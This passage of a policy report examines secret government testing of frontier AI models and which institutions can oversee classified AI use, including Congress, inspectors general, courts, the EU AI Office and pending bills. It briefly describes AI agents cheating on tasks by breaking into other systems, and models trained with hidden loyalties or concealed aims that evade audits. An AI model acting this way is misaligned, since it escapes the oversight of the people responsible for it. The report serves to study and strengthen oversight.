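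The damage from the stolen files would also stay inside the network, so a defender of this arrangement can say that the public has less need to know about them. But the agents would be running on a model closely related to one on general sale, and both models could have the tendency to cheat on a task by breaking into other systems. The developer would need to know about this tendency to correct the public version, and any bank that had given the public version access to its own network would need to know too.

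### The case for keeping tests and weaknesses secret

Some of what has disappeared from the record would be dangerous to publish. Tillipman warns that developers can game a test if they know its contents. A precise account of a weakness would also give attackers a starting point.

ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls and publish the results. Carmakers can also game a published test, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. Regulators could have made that harder by keeping parts of the test unpredictable, which supports the case for secrecy. But independent researchers first exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, which they could do because the cars were on sale. Keeping a test secret is much less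 risky when outsiders can examine the product themselves, which they can't do with a government-only model.

Secret thresholds can also hide mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard for a covered frontier model and to decide which models meet it, and that no outsider can validate the result. If the benchmark missed a type of attack, only a small group could notice.

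For decades, US export controls set public limits for encryption strength and computer performance while officials kept their methods of assessment classified, as Tech Policy Press notes. A company could look up whether it needed a licence for a product without learning how the government would try to break that product. Tillipman proposes a similar approach for frontier models, in which the government would publish its methodology and put the threat details in a classified annex. A public threshold would be harder to write for AI because hacking skill has no simple unit like encryption key length.

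That difficulty does not apply to most of what CAISI used to publish. The centre could publish the model's name, the date and general area of the test, and a broad result, while withholding the questions. It could delay describing a flaw until the developer had fixed it, much as software companies do. For Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have no private access to protect, it could probably publish nearly everything except the attack methods.

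## Who can check models and uses that the public cannot see

Keeping a model or its use secret is easier to justify when someone outside the agency can check it on the public's behalf. An overseer needs access to the model and its records, enough expertise to understand them, and the power to stop what is going wrong. Several institutions have one or two of these, but none has all three for a frontier model on an American classified network.

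| Overseer | What it may see | Expertise in AI | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Secret programmes, as agencies describe them | Thin | Funding, and anything a new law can forbid |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Better on contracts than on models | Nothing directly |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, fewer on intelligence | Some specialists | A contract award, for up to about 100 days |
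| Courts | What the parties file, including secret evidence | None of their own | Almost anything, if someone can bring a case |
| Cleared testers | Models that a developer or agency gives them | Strong | Nothing |
| Developers | From nothing to some of the use, depending on the contract | Strong | Little, without risking the contract |
| The Accord's auditors | A company's internal controls | Not established | Nothing directly |
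| EU AI Office | Documents, the model and its source code | Some, plus outside experts | Sales in the EU |

### Congressional committees

Members of Congress can read classified material without a security clearance, and the law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. But members depend on the intelligence agencies' own accounts, and few have the technical staff to check them. Senator Warner, for example, may have misunderstood what the NSA's director told him about Mythos. Senator Maggie Hassan, the likely next chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* (2026).

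A committee chair can usually demand documents by subpoena but cannot force the administration to comply, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) points out. The House can hold an official who refuses in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A civil suit to enforce the subpoena can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. By comparison, Anthropic launched three successive Mythos models in five months of 2026.

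Companies have more to lose by refusing congressional requests than the administration does. If the administration resists, investigators may turn to companies instead, according to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*. In September, Jim Himes, the likely next chair of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to a defence industry association, urging it to remind members of their obligation to respond to congressional oversight (National Law Review's *The Blue Tsunami* (2026)). Investigators could learn from a developer's emails whether officials had asked it to withhold a model. They would learn much less about how an agency used a model, since the developer may never have seen the logs of that use.

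Congress can stop a programme by refusing to fund it, but the House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). The bill would also forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees. This would help members learn how much an agency spends on a model, but not what the model does.

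### Inspectors general and the GAO

The inspector general of the Department of Defense can read nearly all of the department's records, so the office could check a model's logs against the rules on surveillance, but it can only recommend changes. The defense secretary can also halt an inquiry into intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, although he must explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at the Department of Defense. A judge later held that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

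The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, is harder for a president to pressure. It has its own technology specialists, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI systems. It can read most agency records, but it cannot sue to obtain records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Its auditors could probably find out what the Treasury pays for a chatbot and whether it works, but they would have much more trouble doing the same at the NSA.

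### Courts and losing bidders

Judges have the most direct power to stop the government, as Judge Lin did when she blocked one of the two designations of Anthropic. But they can act only when someone brings a case, and people affected by a secret use of AI seldom know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government would intercept their communications. The government can also give a judge secret evidence that the other side may not read, or argue that a case must end because it would reveal state secrets.

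A company that loses a government contract has an easier route, the bid protest. If it complains to the GAO in time, the agency must normally pause the contract while the GAO decides, usually within 100 days, though the agency can override the pause for urgent reasons. A developer that lost by three points because it did not take part in the government's model review could argue that the tender never mentioned the review, or that officials scored it wrongly. Tillipman doubts that the developer could get access to the classified benchmark behind the score. She also notes that the NSA's director may designate a model whether or not its developer asked for a decision, so a company could face commercial consequences from a process it never entered.

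This check largely does not cover some of the most important AI deals. OpenAI's 2025 award from the Department of Defense was an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement outside most purchasing rules. The GAO generally reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use one. War on the Rocks' *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, a comparison of the House and Senate defence bills, lists a provision that would require agencies to report such agreements publicly in the same way as other contracts.

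### Cleared testers and the developers

Staff at CAISI and at government-funded laboratories understand models far better than most judges or senators, and many hold clearances, but they can test only what a developer or an agency gives them. Congress tried to make testing routine through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes a section requiring test standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies run in classified environments. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for parts of the act, reports in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that another section set up a team to write mandatory assessment rules for the Department of Defense's models. In both cases the agencies write the rules they must follow. The legal research institute LawAI notes that the act also created a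 steering committee on AI but gave it no dedicated staff or budget.

The department's operational testing office reports on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee wanted this office to test autonomous and AI systems against adversaries that adapt. The administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

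A developer's engineers are the other people with the skill to notice misuse, if they can see how the agency uses the model. Even then, the developer could hardly stop a prohibited use without risking the contract, since Presidential Memorandum 11 directs agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling a system that personnel depend on. An engineer with a security clearance could report an abuse to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but would risk their career by doing so.

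### The Accord's auditors

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 promised four layers of checks, according to Crowell & Moring. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members that receives reports from both the team and the auditor. On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps, according to CNA.

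| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and a board committee could meet to review compliance before the company has settled what it must comply with. Early meetings may therefore deal mostly with setting up the process.

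The Accord is voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but the law sets standards and penalties for it. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which supply cloud services for the military's classified networks, did not sign the Accord. Its published terms cover what a company does while it trains and deploys models, and do not mention access to an agency's networks. An auditor might find that OpenAI's monitoring software is well designed without learning what the software detected at the Department of Defense.

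The administration's Super Intelligence Force is also reviewing AI policy. President Trump announced it on 4 October and told it to report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. One of its four leaders, Emil Michael, would be an awkward choice to judge how the government treats its suppliers, because he ran the Department of Defense's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

### The EU's published powers

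The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has firmer powers than any of the American testers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation on a general-purpose model and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the office suspects an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Commission can then restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in court.

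The threshold is public too. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, one large enough to affect the whole EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it has designated. The amount of computing is a crude measure that can catch a harmless model or miss a small, dangerous one. The NSA's classified benchmark tests hacking skill directly, so it may well identify dangerous models more accurately. But because the EU's threshold is public, developers can contest it and outsiders can judge whether it makes sense.

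The Commission has been able to enforce these powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little record of their use. They also don't cover the most secret cases, because the Act excludes military and national security uses and the office has authority only over models that developers put on the European market. If a developer offers a restricted model only to Americans, Europeans probably lose both the chance to use it and the power to inspect it.

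### Few people in control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Its scenarios involve systems much more capable than those of 2025, but its reasoning also applies to less dramatic abuses.

The argument starts from the premise that abusing power requires many people to cooperate. A leader who wants to overturn an election or spy on opponents has always needed soldiers, analysts and clerks, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops did not storm the Russian parliament. History supports this premise well, although large staffs have also carried out terrible orders.

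The argument also depends on AI being able to replace many of those people. In 2026 it could do so only in part. Military models sorted intelligence and wrote code, but people still carried out most operations. Developers can also train a model to obey, which gives a leader an assurance that soldiers cannot. The Department of Defense asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" with good reason, since a model that refuses lawful orders is useless in a war. But a model trained to refuse so rarely would also be less likely to refuse unlawful orders.

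The further premise that few people control the most capable models was mostly untrue for general work in 2026, because the public got models close to the best within weeks. It was closer to the truth for hacking, where selected organisations had functions that the public version blocked, and for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic kept to themselves.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to behave normally. In a similar case, an experiment at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. One experiment with one planted aim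 is limited evidence, but it suggests that most customers and many evaluators don't have enough access to find a hidden aim.

If this is right, misuse becomes harder to detect long before anyone attempts a coup. Suppose an official wants to find out who has been talking to a journalist. If human analysts did the work, perhaps a dozen people would search the phone records and write the report, and all of them would know about it. If an AI agent did it, the evidence might be one official's instruction and a log on a classified network. The log would be better evidence than a clerk's memory, but only if an inspector reads it.

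### Three replies

Defenders of state control reply that voters can remove officials but not company executives. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI company will become too powerful to govern, but a weaker one to the fear that a government will abuse its own systems. Davidson and his co-authors include heads of state among the people who might do so. Elections can still correct a government, and in November 2026 they gave the opposition subpoena power, but voters cannot punish misuse they never hear about.

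Having several suppliers also limits dependence on any one of them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy from more than one developer, and the Department of Defense signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. A hidden loyalty in one company's model is less dangerous if another company's model checks its work. But the department demands "any lawful use" from all eight, so having several suppliers does much less to protect citizens from the state than to protect the state from a rogue developer.

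The third reply is that secret programmes already have overseers with clearances, and that this has worked. Its record is mixed.

One successful outside review of secret work took place in the US nuclear weapons programme. In the early 2000s the government wanted a factory to make new plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, partly because it was unsure how long the old ones would last. Earlier estimates were 45 to 60 years. The weapons laboratories studied how plutonium ages, and JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, reviewed their secret data. In 2006 the government released JASON's unclassified summary, which found that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. This weakened the argument for building the factory quickly. The reviewers had the expertise and data to answer a narrow question, and the government published their answer without revealing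 the secret data.

The failure concerned the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. From May 2006 a secret court of federal judges let the agency collect the records in bulk, on condition that it searched them only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. But the NSA also compared incoming records with a watch list every day. When the court learned of this in January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the required standard. The judges had full clearance and could have stopped the programme, but for almost three years they relied on the agency's inaccurate descriptions of it. The NSA later explained that nobody at the agency had fully understood how the system worked. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

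An AI model on a classified network is closer to the phone records case. It is a complicated system in daily use, few of its operators fully understand it, and developers replace it every few months. A clearance gives an overseer access, but someone also has to test the system independently and more than once. The nuclear example suggests that this is possible.

### What the proposals would reveal

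Tillipman's public standard with a classified annex would also divide the work that the NSA now controls. CAISI would set the standard and accredit outside assessors to carry out the tests, while the NSA would supply only the annex. Developers, courts and Congress could then understand what a designation means. There are manageable risks that a developer could train its model to do well on the published part, and that a spy might steal the weights from one of the additional assessors. CAISI has a small budget and no permanent basis in law, so it could not do the job without help from Congress.

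The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change, in which the Department of Defense would choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the executive order. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers. But several depend on the Department of Defense, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at challenging what the department wants. The extra step would also take time out of a 30-day review.

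The federation also wants NIST, CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A hospital or water company could then see whether it qualified, and an attacker would learn almost nothing useful. This may be the easiest of these reforms to justify. The shared access standards RUSI proposes would do something similar across borders. If governments agreed in advance on who could use a restricted model and under what safeguards, an ally would know what it had to do to keep access. But hackers could target the lists of approved organisations, and a country with weak security could expose everyone else's model.

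### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broadest bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would set national rules for model reports, risk plans, independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a June draft under which developers with more than $500 million in revenue would face two audits a year by CAISI-certified organisations, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Those developers would also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury.

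Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of auditing, said the government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable. That matters if developers can choose among competing auditors, since they might otherwise pick the most lenient. Fathom also wanted the government to have more ways to make a company fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. Under the act, the public and regulators would learn much more about developers. But the sponsors' account describes no duties for the agencies that use the models, so the act would leave checks on classified uses largely as they are.

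The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, so it would cover models that developers use internally. Analysts expect President Trump to veto any bill that he thinks would slow the release of models (Barrientos, 2026, *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath*).

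The annual defence bill deals more directly with government use. Liang describes a Senate committee version that would require AI and autonomous weapons systems to record how they selected targets and let a human operator intervene. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version, which passed 219 to 206 in July, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate bill would also require contractors that use AI to list its components before they win a contract, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. An inspector could then trace which model each product uses.

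Such records would be valuable even if they stayed secret, because inspectors general and committees would know what to ask for. A list of every failure would also reveal the military's weaknesses, which is a good reason to classify the details but not to hide the number of incidents. In early December, negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they had cleared three measures on chip sales to China for inclusion. It was not yet public whether the provisions on AI incidents and human control had survived.

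### What the new Congress has promised

Democrats take control of both chambers when Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Representative Adam Smith, the likely chair of the House Armed Services Committee, wants to bring back its investigations subcommittee, which could examine how the Department of Defense awards contracts. Committees will probably also ask about model testing, according to National Law Review.

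In November, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 colleagues wrote to twelve technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security, including Palantir, to ask about their contracts, data handling and nondisclosure agreements. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes this and other promises from lawmakers. Most of those from late November concerned Nvidia's chip sales to China, so the secret review of models will have to compete for the committees' time. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it will learn only what those contacts are willing and allowed to tell it.
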